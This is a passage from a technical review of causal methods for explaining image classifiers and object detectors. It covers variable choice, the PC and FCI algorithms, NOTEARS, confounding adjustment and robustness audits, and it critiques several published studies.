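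Even without NMS, one object can affect the detection of another. As *Better Matching, Less Forgetting* (2026) explains, DETR replaced NMS with "object queries", which are slots for possible detections, and a training rule that pairs each annotated object with one slot. The network computes these slots together, and each slot's features depend partly on the others. A change to the dog can therefore alter the frisbee's score through the dog's slot, even if the two are far apart in the image.

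An analyst can reduce the problem by choosing one target object per image and treating everything else as part of its context. A second frisbee then becomes a possible cause of the target's score instead of another row in the data. If several rows come from the same image or object, the analyst should allow for this when calculating uncertainty. *Occlusion for Free* has 269 matched detections of heavily occluded pedestrians, but they show only 107 different people. The study calculates its confidence intervals by resampling people, because treating the detections as independent would make the results look more precise than they are.

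The third problem arises when one variable determines another, or nearly does. A frisbee that faces the camera fills about 79% of its box, so the box's area almost determines the frisbee's pixel count. Among frisbees with the same box area, pixel count hardly varies and so cannot show any association with the score. The same is true of box area among frisbees with the same pixel count. An algorithm that learns the graph from such associations could delete the arrow to the score from either variable, or from both. Chalupka and colleagues give the extreme case, in which x and 2x cannot be separate causes. Sani and colleagues assume that their data contain no such pairs. The usual solution is to keep only one of the two variables.

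The frisbee graph comes close to breaking this rule. If every photo used the same lens and every frisbee had the same diameter, the camera's distance would nearly determine the apparent size of a frisbee facing the camera. The two variables can be separated only because frisbees come in different sizes and tilt in flight, and because people zoom in.

There can be too many variables even when none of them determines another. Sani and colleagues used bird photographs labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes, many combinations of which rarely or never occurred. They merged the attributes into 26 variables. For example, four attributes for a solid, spotted, striped or multi-coloured back became one variable, with a fifth value for missing data. Even if each of the 26 variables had only two values, there would be about 67 million possible combinations, far more than the 3,538 images in the dataset.

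### Annotated and discovered variables

People can assign the values by looking at the images, but annotations contain gaps and mistakes. In the chest X-ray data that Sani and colleagues used, a finding counted as present if the radiologist's written report mentioned it and as absent otherwise, even if the radiologist had seen it. Sani and colleagues also note that their annotations did not cover properties of the whole image, such as lighting or scanner settings, which might have been informative.

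Another detector can do the labelling at much lower cost. *DASH* (2025) used OWLv2, a detector that accepts object names as text, to decide whether images contained particular objects, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Most of the errors came from a few categories. OWLv2 missed clearly visible pots and taps, and it did not count vans or trucks as cars, though whether that is an error depends partly on what "car" means. Such errors can bias an estimated effect, especially if the labelling detector resembles the one under study. Both may miss the same half-hidden dog, and the data will then record no dog in exactly the pictures where the detector under study had trouble finding one.

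Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, looked for variables inside the network instead. They studied one image classifier that recognises bird species and two that recognise pedestrians. At three or four depths in each classifier, they inserted an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the classifier's internal activity into a set of feature maps and then reconstructs it. They trained the autoencoders mainly to preserve the classifier's final output, with extra penalties that favoured sparse and smooth maps, which are easier to interpret.

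They intervened by setting whole feature maps to zero, each independently with probability 0.1, and recorded the effects on the later features and the output. They then averaged each map over the image, sorted the averages into two bins, and used the results to fit a Bayesian network, a graph with a table of probabilities at each node. Following the classifier's structure, they drew arrows to each feature from all the features at the previous depth, and learned only the probabilities from the experiment.

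For one of the pedestrian classifiers, the largest expected causal effect was 0.175. A feature that seemed to follow a person's outline had an effect of 0.097, and one that seemed to pick out feet had an effect of 0.0007. Harradon and colleagues therefore suggest that the visibility of feet may matter little. However, their measure compares setting a feature with leaving it alone, which can understate the importance of a feature that is nearly always active. If a feature is active in 90% of images and raises the probability of "pedestrian" from 0.1 to 0.9, the overall probability is 0.82. Setting the feature to active then adds only 0.08, although the ACE, which compares active with inactive, is 0.80.

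The names are also uncertain. The researchers chose "feet" based on what they saw in the map and in similar images, but they did not test whether removing feet from a photograph would switch the feature off. Averaging over the image causes another problem for detectors, because in a picture of two pedestrians the average does not show which one produced the activity.

*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) finds variables that have names from the start, again for image classifiers. A vision-language model, Gemma 3 27B, lists concepts for each image, and a second model, SAM 3, draws a mask around each one. An inpainting model then removes the masked region and fills the gap, and the drop in the predicted class's score measures the concept's contribution. On Broden, a collection of images with annotated objects, parts and materials, OCCAM produced usable concepts for 99.6% of images,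 compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM, an earlier method that needs access to the classifier's internals. For the classifier ResNet50, removing a concept lowered confidence by 47% on average, and removing the most influential one in each image lowered it by 94%, compared with 44% and 84% for CE-FAM.

The method can suggest variables that an annotator might not list. For the class "volleyball", several image-text models depended on people's hair, and two were also sensitive to smiling faces.

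But the large falls in confidence partly reflect how much of the picture each edit removed. For a class of parrot, the concepts with the largest effects included "parrot", "avian", "macaw" and "plumage", while "beak" and "eye" had small ones. Removing the "macaw" deletes the whole bird, whereas removing the beak leaves most of it in place. This is a simpler explanation than the one in a language model's summary of the results, which suggested that the classifier does not rely mainly on the beak and eye. Russo and colleagues adjusted for the size of the mask in their experiment on image-text models but not in the average falls above. The four concepts with large effects are also nearly one variable under several names, which is the problem of x and 2x again.

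OCCAM also discards any concept for which SAM 3 cannot produce a mask. Blur, dim light and camera distance are therefore unlikely to become variables, even if they affect the score more than any object does. Russo and colleagues checked for editing artefacts by comparing the original and edited images as two large groups. The groups were very similar, but individual pictures could still contain artefacts. They also combined the results into a graph, but its links record facts such as which concept appeared in which image. They measured only each edit's effect on the class score, which provides no direct evidence that one concept affects another.

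Before OCCAM existed, Sani and colleagues tried several automatic methods, found none that suited their purpose, and concluded that human judgement may be indispensable at this stage. OCCAM makes it easier to draw up a first list, but someone studying a frisbee detector would still have to merge synonyms, remove concepts that overlap the frisbee and add properties that have no mask.

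## Learning the graph from data

Once the variables are chosen, the analyst can put the data in a table. For the frisbee detector, the table might have one row for each annotated frisbee and columns for the camera's distance, whether a dog is present, the frisbee's apparent size and the detector's score. The analyst could draw the graph's arrows from what they know about parks and cameras. Causal discovery algorithms try to infer them from the table, without anyone editing the images.

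### From independence tests to arrows

Constraint-based algorithms use the independences in the data to narrow down the graph, since different graphs imply different independences. The classic one is PC, named after the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. If the frisbee graph is correct and every test result is correct, PC proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables. Four variables need six lines.
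2. Test each pair for independence, first across all rows, then among rows that share the same value of one other variable, then of two, and so on. When a test finds independence, delete the line and record which variables the test held fixed. The line between dog and size goes because the two are unrelated among photographs taken from one distance. The line between distance and score goes once dog and size are both fixed.
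3. Find the colliders. Look for a variable B with lines to A and C, where no line joins A to C. If the test that separated A from C did not hold B fixed, B is a common effect of the two, and both lines get an arrowhead at B. Dog and size both have lines to the score, and fixing distance alone separated them, so both arrows point into the score.
4. Propagate the arrows. If an arrow runs from A into B, a plain line joins B to C, and no line joins A to C, the plain line becomes an arrow from B to C. Otherwise B would be a collider that step 3 had missed. Further rules exclude cycles.

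Step 3 works because holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes, so a collider can never help to separate them.

The lines between distance and dog and between distance and size stay undirected. Distance may affect both dog and size, but a photographer might also step back because a dog has run into view, in which case dog affects distance, which affects size. Both graphs imply the same independences, so no test on this table could tell them apart.

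PC assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that cancel out. It also assumes that the table includes every common cause of its variables. If nobody recorded the distance, for example, dog and size would be associated in every test. PC would then keep the line between them, and a line in a PC graph can only mean that one variable affects the other.

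### Allowing for hidden common causes

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) does not assume that the table includes every common cause. It also begins by deleting lines and finding colliders, but each end of a line can have one of three marks. An arrowhead at a variable means that the variable does not cause the one at the other end, a tail means that it does, and a circle means that the data do not determine which is true. The result is a partial ancestral graph (PAG).

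Sani and colleagues run FCI on a table of image features and a model's output, with one constraint that is assumed rather than learned from the data, that the output causes none of the features. Every edge between a feature and the output therefore has an arrowhead at the output, and only the mark at the feature end remains to be determined.

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dog → score | The dog affects the score, directly or through other variables |
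| dog ↔ score | The dog does not affect the score, and some unmeasured variable affects both |
| dog o→ score | The dog affects the score, or an unmeasured variable affects both, or both are true |
| no edge | Holding some set of the measured variables fixed makes dog and score independent |

If the table contains only dog, size and score, all three pairs stay associated in every test. FCI can then report only dog o→ score and size o→ score. Adding another column might let FCI report more, but adding more photographs would not.

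Suppose the analyst adds a variable for whether the park bans dogs. The ban affects the dog variable but is independent of how large frisbees look. The ban and size become dependent when a test holds the dog variable fixed, so dog is a collider between them and the edge from the ban has an arrowhead at dog. The ban is also independent of the score once dog and size are fixed. If dog did not affect the score, it would be a collider between the ban and the score too, and holding it fixed would make them dependent. The edge between dog and score must therefore have a tail at dog, so FCI reports dog → score even though nobody recorded the distance.

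The simplest way to get a definite arrow from a feature to the output is to have another variable with an arrowhead into that feature and no edge to the output. FCI also has rules that use longer chains of edges, which would give definite arrows from dog and size in the original four-variable table, where nothing has an arrowhead into either. But all these rules need at least one measured variable without an edge to the output. If every variable had an edge to the output, a separate hidden common cause behind each edge would explain the data equally well. An analyst who wants definite arrows should therefore include some variables that probably affect the detector only through other variables.

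### The shapes simulation

To show that FCI can separate causes from bystanders, Sani and colleagues adapted the example of horizontal and vertical bars from Chalupka and colleagues. Their black-and-white images can contain a horizontal bar (H), a vertical bar (V), a circle (C) and a rectangle (R), and the behaviour Y either occurs or does not:

```
U1, U2 ~ Uniform(0, 1)
H ~ Bernoulli(U1)
V ~ Bernoulli(1 − U1)
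C ~ Bernoulli(U2)
R ~ Bernoulli(expit(0.75H + 0.5C))
Y ~ Bernoulli(expit(−0.5 + 2.5V + 1.75C))
```

Bernoulli(p) is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and expit turns any number into a probability. Only V and C affect the behaviour. Its probability rises from 38% in images with neither to 98% in images with both. Horizontal bars and circles make rectangles more likely. The two kinds of bar share the cause U1, which makes one kind more likely and the other less likely.

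The researchers generated 5,000 images and trained a ResNet18 image classifier to predict the behaviour from the pixels. It classified 81% of 2,000 test images correctly. Because the behaviour is partly random, the equations imply that no classifier could do better than about 81%. The network had therefore probably learned to use both V and C.

They then left the circle (C) out of the table, as an analyst with an incomplete list of features might, and ran FCI on H, V, R and the network's output. If the output depends only on V and C, the graph follows from two independences.

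1. V and R are independent given H, so their line goes. H and the output are independent given V, so their line goes too. The four remaining lines form a ring: H–V, V–output, output–R and R–H.
2. R lies between H and the output, and the test that separated them held only V fixed. R is therefore a collider, with arrowheads from H and from the output.
3. The output lies between V and R, and the test that separated those two held only H fixed. The output is a collider too. (The rule that the output causes no feature gives the same arrowhead.)
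4. The line between R and the output now has an arrowhead at each end: R ↔ output.
5. V lies between H and the output and was in the set that separated them, so it is not a collider. Nothing has an arrowhead into V, and its edge stays V o→ output.

FCI's graph thus correctly implies that adding or removing rectangles would not change the output, and the double-headed edge shows that some cause is missing from the table. PC would have failed here because steps 2 and 3 require arrowheads at both ends of one line, which its graphs cannot contain. If the analyst then applied the ordering rule, the line would become a false arrow from R to the output. FCI's graph shows only that V may be a cause. A recorded coin flip that affected only vertical bars would have turned the circle into a tail, as the ban on dogs did.

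The paper's text wrongly describes H in this example as independent of the behaviour until someone conditions on R. By the equations, the behaviour occurs in 69% of images with a horizontal bar and 81% of images without one, because horizontal bars tend to replace vertical ones. The learned graph is still right, since it requires only that H and the output be independent given V.

### Birds and chest X-rays

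To run a test on real photographs, Sani and colleagues started with 11,788 images of birds. They kept the 5,514 that fitted nine broad groups, such as sparrows, then removed images from the largest groups, which left 3,538. They trained ResNet18 on 2,489 of these, and it classified 86.57% of the 529 test images correctly. They ran FCI on a table containing the network's predicted group and the 26 merged attributes.

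A few wrong test results can change the whole graph, so the researchers ran FCI on 50 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing images at random, with repeats, from the original dataset. They used the chi-squared test with a 5% threshold and held at most four attributes fixed at once. The limit matters because each additional fixed attribute divides the images into smaller subsets. Four attributes with three values each would split 3,538 images into 81 subsets of about 44, and each subset would be spread over a table of nine bird groups by the values of the attribute being tested.

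FCI most often drew a → or o→ edge to the network's answer from wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. Throat colour was a weaker candidate, and most other attributes had no stable link to the answer.

The second experiment used 120 chest X-rays with pneumonia, 119 controls, and seven findings from the radiologists' reports. The researchers reserved 50 images for testing and report an accuracy of 74.55%, which is impossible on 50 images (41 correct out of 55 would give it). They ran FCI on 100 bootstrap samples. The stable possible causes of the answer "pneumonia" were atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration, and effusion (fluid around the lung). Their edges were definite arrows in some samples and had a circle in others.

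The researchers found these results reassuring because the features make sense for each task, though they say they have no expertise in birds or lungs. They also tried two popular heat-map methods, LIME and SHAP, which highlighted the bird or large parts of the lung but could not separate a wing's shape from its pattern.

The evidence for these features is weaker than it looks. The stability count includes both definite arrows and circled ones, and a hidden common cause alone could produce a circled edge. An obvious candidate is the bird's true group, which is not in the table and affects its wings, its tail and everything else the network might use. The bootstrap samples also seem to include the network's training images, where its prediction probably matches the true group almost every time. For those images, the graph may reflect how features vary between groups of birds more than how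 the network uses them.

The X-ray data have a more specific problem because the researchers chose controls whose reports listed no findings. All seven variables are therefore 0 in every control, so any image with an effusion is a pneumonia case. A network that detected pneumonia from a different sign would still predict it more often for images with an effusion.

### What changes for a detector

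Both experiments used classifiers. With a detector, each row of the table is an object, and the outcome might be the detector's score at the object's true box. One advantage is that if every row is an annotated frisbee, the true class is constant and cannot confound anything.

Choosing one target frisbee per image also matters here, because several rows from one image can make a test keep edges that it should delete. The table must include the frisbees that the detector missed, because Sani and colleagues use a form of PAG that does not account for selection.

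Scores and sizes are also continuous, while the chi-squared test needs categories. Suppose the analyst sorts frisbees into small, medium and large. Frisbees in the "small" group still differ in size, and those with dogs nearby tend to be farther away and therefore smaller. Dog and score then remain associated within the group, so FCI keeps an edge between them even if the dog has no effect on the score. Tests for continuous variables avoid the sorting but require their own assumptions.

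The ordering rule holds for still photographs. In a moving car, however, a detection can make the car brake, which changes the images the camera records next. The analyst then needs separate variables for each moment.

### Testing one feature given the label

A simpler approach tests one feature at a time without learning a graph. In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler start from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two variables are associated, one causes the other or a third causes both. A prediction cannot cause a feature of the image, and in their graph the only common cause of the two is the true class. If the feature and the prediction are still associated among images of the same class, the feature must affect the prediction.

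They first tried this on a toy problem with a known answer. A small network had to tell noisy pictures of a box from noisy pictures of a cross. Seven patterns of two by three pixels appeared in every box and in no cross, and the network was only large enough to learn one of them. All seven were almost perfectly correlated with the network's output (r² of at least 0.978). Once the test held the class fixed, only the pattern the network had learned was still associated with the output. The other six had p-values of 0.384 or more.

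Reimers and colleagues then tested ML-GCN and SRN, two image classifiers that list all the classes in a COCO photograph. For each of the 80 classes, they asked whether the object's area and position affected its recognition score.

| Feature | Classes where it mattered, ML-GCN | Classes where it mattered, SRN |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
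| Top or bottom half | 25 | 32 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 1 |

The contrast between vertical and horizontal position makes sense, since ML-GCN's training included mirror images. Area made no detectable difference for toasters and hairdryers, and the researchers suggest that the network may recognise these from context. But each class appears in fewer than 75 images, compared with an average of 1,267, so the test may have had too little data. The same may be true of their study of a classifier for two sparrow species, which used only 120 images. It found no sign that the network used the yellow patch near the eye or the white throat that distinguish the birds.

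A positive result has a different problem, because the true class is rarely the only common cause. In the frisbee graph, every row has the same class, yet dog and score are associated through distance and size. Under the test, the dog would count as relevant even if it had no effect on the score. Reimers and colleagues avoid this in theory by defining the network's other features as independent of the one under test, but features of real photographs are seldom independent. Objects higher in a picture are often farther away and look smaller, so for some of the 51 classes, the result for vertical position may reflect area. FCI could check this by holding area fixed as well.

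*Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, by Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, shows the problem in a later application of the test to two image classifiers that judge whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. Using 194 test images, they found that both classifiers used the diameter of the cauliflower's head and the brightness of the image. The basic version also used the recording date, but the adjusted version did not. The classifiers receive only the images, so the date must stand for something visible in them. The photographs' brightness differed from day to day, probably because of the weather, and the plants grew between visits. Penzel and colleagues also ran three independence tests on each feature, because theorists have proved that no such test is reliable for every kind of data. FCI and PC depend on the same tests and run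 many more of them.

Another easy mistake is to use the true label as the outcome in the table instead of the model's output. In *A Comparison of Causal Discovery and Explainable AI (XAI) for Image Datasets*, Rawal, Raglin and colleagues ran PC on 17 attributes of tigers and zebras, with 500 images of each animal. The resulting graph showed eleven direct causes of the classification, including diet and strength. They present this as an advantage over LIME, which can highlight only what is visible. But a classifier cannot respond to a diet that the picture does not show. They drew the graph before running their classifier, so the outcome in the graph appears to be the animal's true label, in which case the graph does not explain the classifier's output.

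### Scoring whole graphs

Score-based algorithms score each candidate graph by how well it fits the data, usually with a penalty for extra edges, and search for the graph with the best score. Greedy equivalence search, a standard example, starts with no edges, adds them as long as the score improves, and then removes edges as long as that improves the score further.

The number of possible graphs grows so fast that searching them one by one soon becomes impractical. NOTEARS, which Zheng, Aragam and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns the search into a smooth optimisation problem. A table of weights W has one entry for each possible arrow among d variables, and the algorithm adjusts all the entries together to predict each variable from its causes with the smallest squared error. One condition rules out cycles:

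trace(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

W ∘ W squares every weight, and the matrix exponential adds up the routes of every length from one variable to another. The left side measures the total weight of the routes from a variable back to itself, and it is zero only when no such routes exist.

The squared error makes the result depend on the units of measurement. Take only distance and size, with correlation r, and ignore the penalty for extra arrows. The two possible graphs have these errors:

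distance → size: Var(distance) + (1 − r²) · Var(size)

size → distance: Var(size) + (1 − r²) · Var(distance)

NOTEARS always points the arrow between distance and size to the variable with the larger variance, because that direction gives the smaller loss. If distances vary by about 3 metres and frisbee widths by about 20 pixels, it correctly draws the arrow from distance to size. If the analyst records the same widths as fractions of the image's width, they vary by only about 0.02, and NOTEARS reverses the arrow. Rescaling both variables to the same variance makes the loss equal in both directions. The ordering rule prevents such reversals for arrows into the detector's score, but not for arrows among scene variables.

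In a small study of images, *Causal Inference Applied to Explaining the Appearance of Shadow Phenomena* (2023) used NOTEARS to check a graph in which light, a sphere and a surface together cause a shadow. Each of the four variables was either present or absent. The first run took almost five minutes and produced a graph that made little sense to the researchers. They then constrained the algorithm to treat light, sphere and surface as independent, and it returned the graph they expected in under ten seconds. This is weak support for the graph, because the constraint settled three of its six possible links in advance. The graph also describes the scene rather than the output of a detector, because its outcome variable is the shadow itself.

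### From heat maps to a graph

An analyst without a list of features could start by asking people what a heat map highlights. *CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022) builds a full pipeline on this idea for image classifiers.

1. Make a heat map for each image.
2. Ask crowd workers to name the objects in the bright regions, with their colours and shapes.
3. Build a causal graph over these concepts and the classifier's answer.
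4. Estimate each concept's effect by linear regression, adjusting for the confounders in the graph.
5. Use the fitted equations to answer what-if questions, such as whether the classifier would still say "kitchen" without the chair.

The study compared two strategies for step 3. The first is a template that the researchers wrote themselves, in which every object affects its colour, its shape and the answer, and colour and shape also affect the answer. Only the list of concepts comes from the data. The second strategy learns from data but considers two variables at a time, so it cannot check whether a third explains their association. The "interventions" in step 4 are calculations on the annotations, not edits to images.

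The evaluation used two classifiers, Inception V3 and SqueezeNet, and 565 annotations that 58 workers made of 275 images. The researchers deliberately biased the classifiers, for example by training them on teaspoons with yellow backgrounds and fish slices with green ones. With the template, yellow was among the five strongest concepts for Inception V3's "teaspoon", with an effect of 0.43. But green had a slightly stronger effect on "teaspoon", at 0.46, and was missing from the five strongest concepts for "fish slice". For dinner cutlery, the method found both of the planted colours, bronze and black, but it found planted shapes less often.

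The other checks are less encouraging. Biswas and colleagues tested whether classifiers were right more often on images with a class's five strongest concepts than on images with its five weakest. On average, this held in 43% of cases for Inception V3 and 57% for SqueezeNet with the template, and in 38% and 50% with the learned graphs. They also collected new images showing the strongest concepts for each class. The expected class was the classifier's top prediction for 34% to 41% of these images, depending on the settings, and among its top two for 68% to 74%. Guessing among the three classes would give 33% and 67%, though Biswas and colleagues treat the second range as a success.

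Step 2 may be part of the problem. Workers were looking at the bright regions, so their annotations may have omitted concepts that were in the image. Only one person annotated each image. The researchers acknowledge this, and that a linear model may fit a neural network badly.

### Scenes with a known graph

Real photographs come without a true causal graph to check a learned one against, so some researchers render scenes from equations they choose. *CAUSAL3D* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) contains 19 such datasets. Eight follow physical laws, such as how a weight stretches a spring, and eleven follow invented rules, such as that a cube's volume is always 1.5 times a ball's. Each dataset has two to five variables and 10,000 samples.

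They gave the exact values of the variables to seven discovery algorithms, including PC and NOTEARS, and to one system based on a language model, so annotation errors could not affect the results. They scored each result by F1, which combines the share of true arrows found with the share of reported arrows that are true. Scores varied between methods but generally fell as the number of variables rose from two to five, and a table for a detector could easily have twenty variables.

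Some of the failures probably come from the datasets, whose published equations have no noise terms. In one scene, B = 4A and C = −10A + 10B, so C = 30A. All three variables are then multiples of one another, and no independence test can recover the arrows. A correct arrow can also be weak evidence that a method works. For the ball and the cube, B = 1.5A, and NOTEARS would find the right arrow on unscaled data simply because B varies more.

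The researchers also showed a few images of each scene to vision-language models from 2024, now several generations old, and asked them for the graph. The models did much better on the physical scenes than on the invented ones, which suggests that they relied on prior knowledge of physics. The researchers also asked them to predict the result of changing a variable. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku were right at least 96% of the time for mirrors and lenses, but scored 50%, 0% and 13% respectively for a magnetic field.

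*CAUSAL3D* provides little evidence about the most important case for a detector, in which the table omits a common cause. The algorithms it tested received every variable in each scene and did not include FCI. The shapes simulation is still the closest test of whether an algorithm can detect a missing cause of a network's output, but it has only four measured variables.

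## Confounding and other sources of bias

A causal graph shows which variables may affect a detector's output, but an analyst still has to estimate the size of each effect. Confounding is the best-known source of error in estimates from ordinary photographs, and back-door adjustment can remove it if the analyst has recorded the right variables.

### Adjusting for distance

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 park photographs with one frisbee in each. The analyst records whether the camera was near or far, whether a dog is in the frame, and whether the detector found the frisbee. (The numbers are invented.)

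| Frisbees detected | With a dog | Without a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Near shots | 95 of 100 (95%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Far shots | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All shots | 295 of 500 (59%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

Across all the photographs, the dog seems to lower the detection rate by 21 percentage points. Yet at each distance, the detector detects the frisbee more often with a dog in the frame. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because 80% of the photographs with dogs are far shots, compared with 20% of those without, and distant frisbees are harder to detect.

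Back-door adjustment, here over distances instead of contexts, corrects for this by giving each distance the same weight in both groups:

P(detected | do(dog = x)) = Σ P(detected | dog = x, distance = d) · P(distance = d)

Half of all the photographs are near shots, so both weights are 0.5:

- with a dog: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%
- without a dog: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

The dog's apparent effect of −21 points becomes an ACE of +7.5 points.

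The formula gives the right answer only if the dog affects none of the adjustment variables and those variables together block every path between dog and detection that begins with an arrow into the dog. The second condition can be hard to judge without drawing the graph. An example graph in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023), a set of lecture slides on driving safety, shows why.

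In the frisbee example, suppose photographers stand farther back in areas where dogs run off the lead, and also when they have a long lens. Such areas bring more dogs into the frame, and long lenses make the frisbee sharper. Distance is still a confounder, but it is now also a collider between the area and the lens. Among far shots, a photographer without a long lens is more likely to be in an off-lead area, so adjusting for distance alone creates a new association between dogs and blurry frisbees. The analyst has to adjust for distance and either the area or the lens.

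### Correlations and matched comparisons

Many studies of detectors report associations without adjusting for confounding. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, examined 21 factors that might make a network miss pedestrians. They tested six networks, including Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, on a synthetic dataset of more than 200,000 samples, and five of the six on CityPersons, a set of about 3,500 real street images. They measured how each factor that varies between pedestrians correlated with recall, the share of annotated pedestrians that a network found.

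The nine factors kept as "performance limiting" were occlusion, distance, the height of the pedestrian's bounding box, crowding, fog, wetness, and three measures of edge strength around the pedestrian and in the background. Occlusion had the strongest association with recall.

A factor qualified only if recall varied with it in a way that did not simply follow how often each of its values occurred in the data, because a network may do badly on rare cases when it saw few of them in training. This check does not address confounding between the factors. A pedestrian 40 metres away looks about a quarter as tall as one 10 metres away, so distance and box height may largely measure the same thing. Crowding and occlusion also tend to occur together, since people in a crowd hide one another. Bayzidi and colleagues excluded pedestrians more than 50 metres away, partly to make the other factors easier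 to assess, but the remaining distances still vary widely.

They argue that nobody can separate the factors' contributions within a single image, so the analysis has to cover the whole dataset. However, if two factors vary together throughout the dataset, analyzing more images does not separate their contributions.

Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, compared pedestrians in similar situations. They tested DeepLabv3+, a segmentation model that labels every pixel rather than drawing boxes, on 7,394 street scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, which builds its pedestrians from a fixed set of 3D figures. The outcome was the IoU between a pedestrian's true pixels and the pixels the model labelled as a pedestrian. Two of the figures, numbers 9 and 23, had much lower IoU than the others.

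To find out whether the figures themselves were responsible, the researchers paired pedestrians as follows:

1. Take two figures, such as 9 and 4, and start with the one that has fewer pedestrians in the data.
2. For each of its pedestrians, find the most similar pedestrian of the other figure. Similarity covers distance, the visible share of the body, pixel count, box area and horizontal position, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
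3. Discard pairs that differ by more than 0.2 on the combined measure.
4. Average the difference in IoU over the remaining pairs.

The table shows how far each weak figure fell behind four strong ones, before and after matching.

| Strong figure | Gap to figure 9, all | Gap to figure 9, matched | Gap to figure 23, all | Gap to figure 23, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
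| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Most of figure 9's disadvantage disappeared after matching, so it seems to have come from the situations in which the figure appeared. The strong figures also did badly in those situations. Figure 4 pedestrians that matched a figure 9 pedestrian had a mean IoU of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the other figure 4 pedestrians. Figure 23's disadvantage grew slightly after matching. Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that more training images of figure 23 might help, while more of figure 9 probably would not.

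Matching was useful here because without it an engineer would have treated the two figures alike. However, it removes only the differences that the five measures capture. If the simulator had placed figure 23 mostly against dark walls, for example, matching would not have revealed it. Figure 23 also had only about half as many examples as figure 26, so the cause may be its rarity in training rather than its appearance.

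### An audit with an expert's graph

Researchers can rarely check an adjusted estimate on real photographs, because they don't know the true effect. In *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (WACV 2026), Drenkow, Paul and colleagues created image collections for which they could calculate that effect.

Camera settings can confound explanations of why an object detector fails. In dim light, a photographer can open the aperture, which puts more of the scene out of focus; lengthen the exposure, which blurs anything that moves; or raise the sensor's sensitivity, which adds noise. Photographers choose these settings together, so the resulting faults also occur together, and an unadjusted comparison of images cannot show which fault makes the detector fail.

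1. Someone who knows the camera and the setting draws a graph of the imaging factors. The method does not learn any part of the graph from data.
2. For each factor, software uses the graph to work out which other factors to adjust for. In one of the graphs, Gaussian blur needed no adjustment, impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels) needed adjustment for blur, and shot noise needed adjustment for both.
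3. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, learns to predict from the factor and its adjustment variables whether the model under test is right.
4. For every image, the forest makes one prediction with the factor set to its lower value and one with it set to its higher value. The average difference is the estimated ACE.

The last two steps replace the frisbee table when there are too many groups to tabulate.

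For the test, the researchers generated ten random graphs, each containing five types of image corruption, with a 0.5 probability of an arrow between any two. The corruptions included noise, blur, low contrast and pixelation, each with a severity of 0, 1 or 2. For each graph, they sampled severities for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard classification dataset, and corrupted the images accordingly. They adapted this procedure from RobustCLEVR, a 2023 benchmark that two of them created for models that divide a scene into objects.

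They then ran three image classifiers (ResNet50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B) on the results. To measure the true effect of a corruption, they removed the arrows pointing into it in the causal graph, set its severity to 0 for every image and then to 1, and resampled the other severities. They then compared the classifier's accuracy on the two sets of images.

An earlier version of the paper, which Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024) released as a preprint under the same title, lists every true and estimated effect. For ConvNeXt-B in one of the ten collections, the changes in accuracy were:

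| Corruption | True effect (points) | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | −22.5 | −21.8 |
| Impulse noise | −12.5 | −9.8 |
| Gaussian noise | −4.9 | −4.2 |
| Gaussian blur | −2.4 | −2.1 |
| Pixelation | −2.4 | −1.9 |

Across all ten collections, the average error was 0.91 points for ConvNeXt-B, 0.76 for ResNet50 and 0.79 for Swin-B. The true effects ranged from slightly above zero to −28.9 points.

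The effects also depended heavily on which other corruptions the image had. Impulse noise lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 29.1 points on its own but by only 6.3 to 12.5 points in the mixed collections. Low contrast lowered accuracy more in the mixed collections, by 23.2 to 28.0 points, compared with 14.1 on its own. The usual robustness tests, which apply one corruption at a time, would therefore have ranked the two in the wrong order. Part of the difference arises because changing one corruption in a mixture also changes the corruptions it affects.

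Drenkow and colleagues then repeated the estimates with wrong graphs. Deleting up to four arrows raised the average error by 0.38 to 0.44 points, depending on the classifier, while adding up to four raised it by no more than 0.04. Theory predicts this asymmetry. If the graph includes every common cause, an extra arrow at worst leads the analyst to adjust for a variable unnecessarily, whereas a missing arrow can cause the analyst to overlook a confounder. An analyst who is unsure whether an arrow exists but sure of its direction should therefore include it.

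The small loss from missing arrows is weak evidence that the method tolerates an incomplete graph. Five variables have ten possible arrows, so the random graphs had about five each on average, and removing four would usually leave very little of the graph. If the estimates still barely changed, the corruptions were probably only weakly confounded to begin with. In the frisbee example, by contrast, leaving out a single confounder shifts the estimate by 28.5 points.

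The researchers also deleted only arrows, not whole variables. Their method assumes that the graph includes all the important imaging factors and that the analyst has measured them. They consider this realistic because engineers understand cameras well. It was true in the simulation because the researchers set every severity themselves and drew it without regard to what the photograph showed. But in real photographs, evening changes both the light and what people photograph. The researchers wanted to use real images but found no public dataset with enough information about camera settings.

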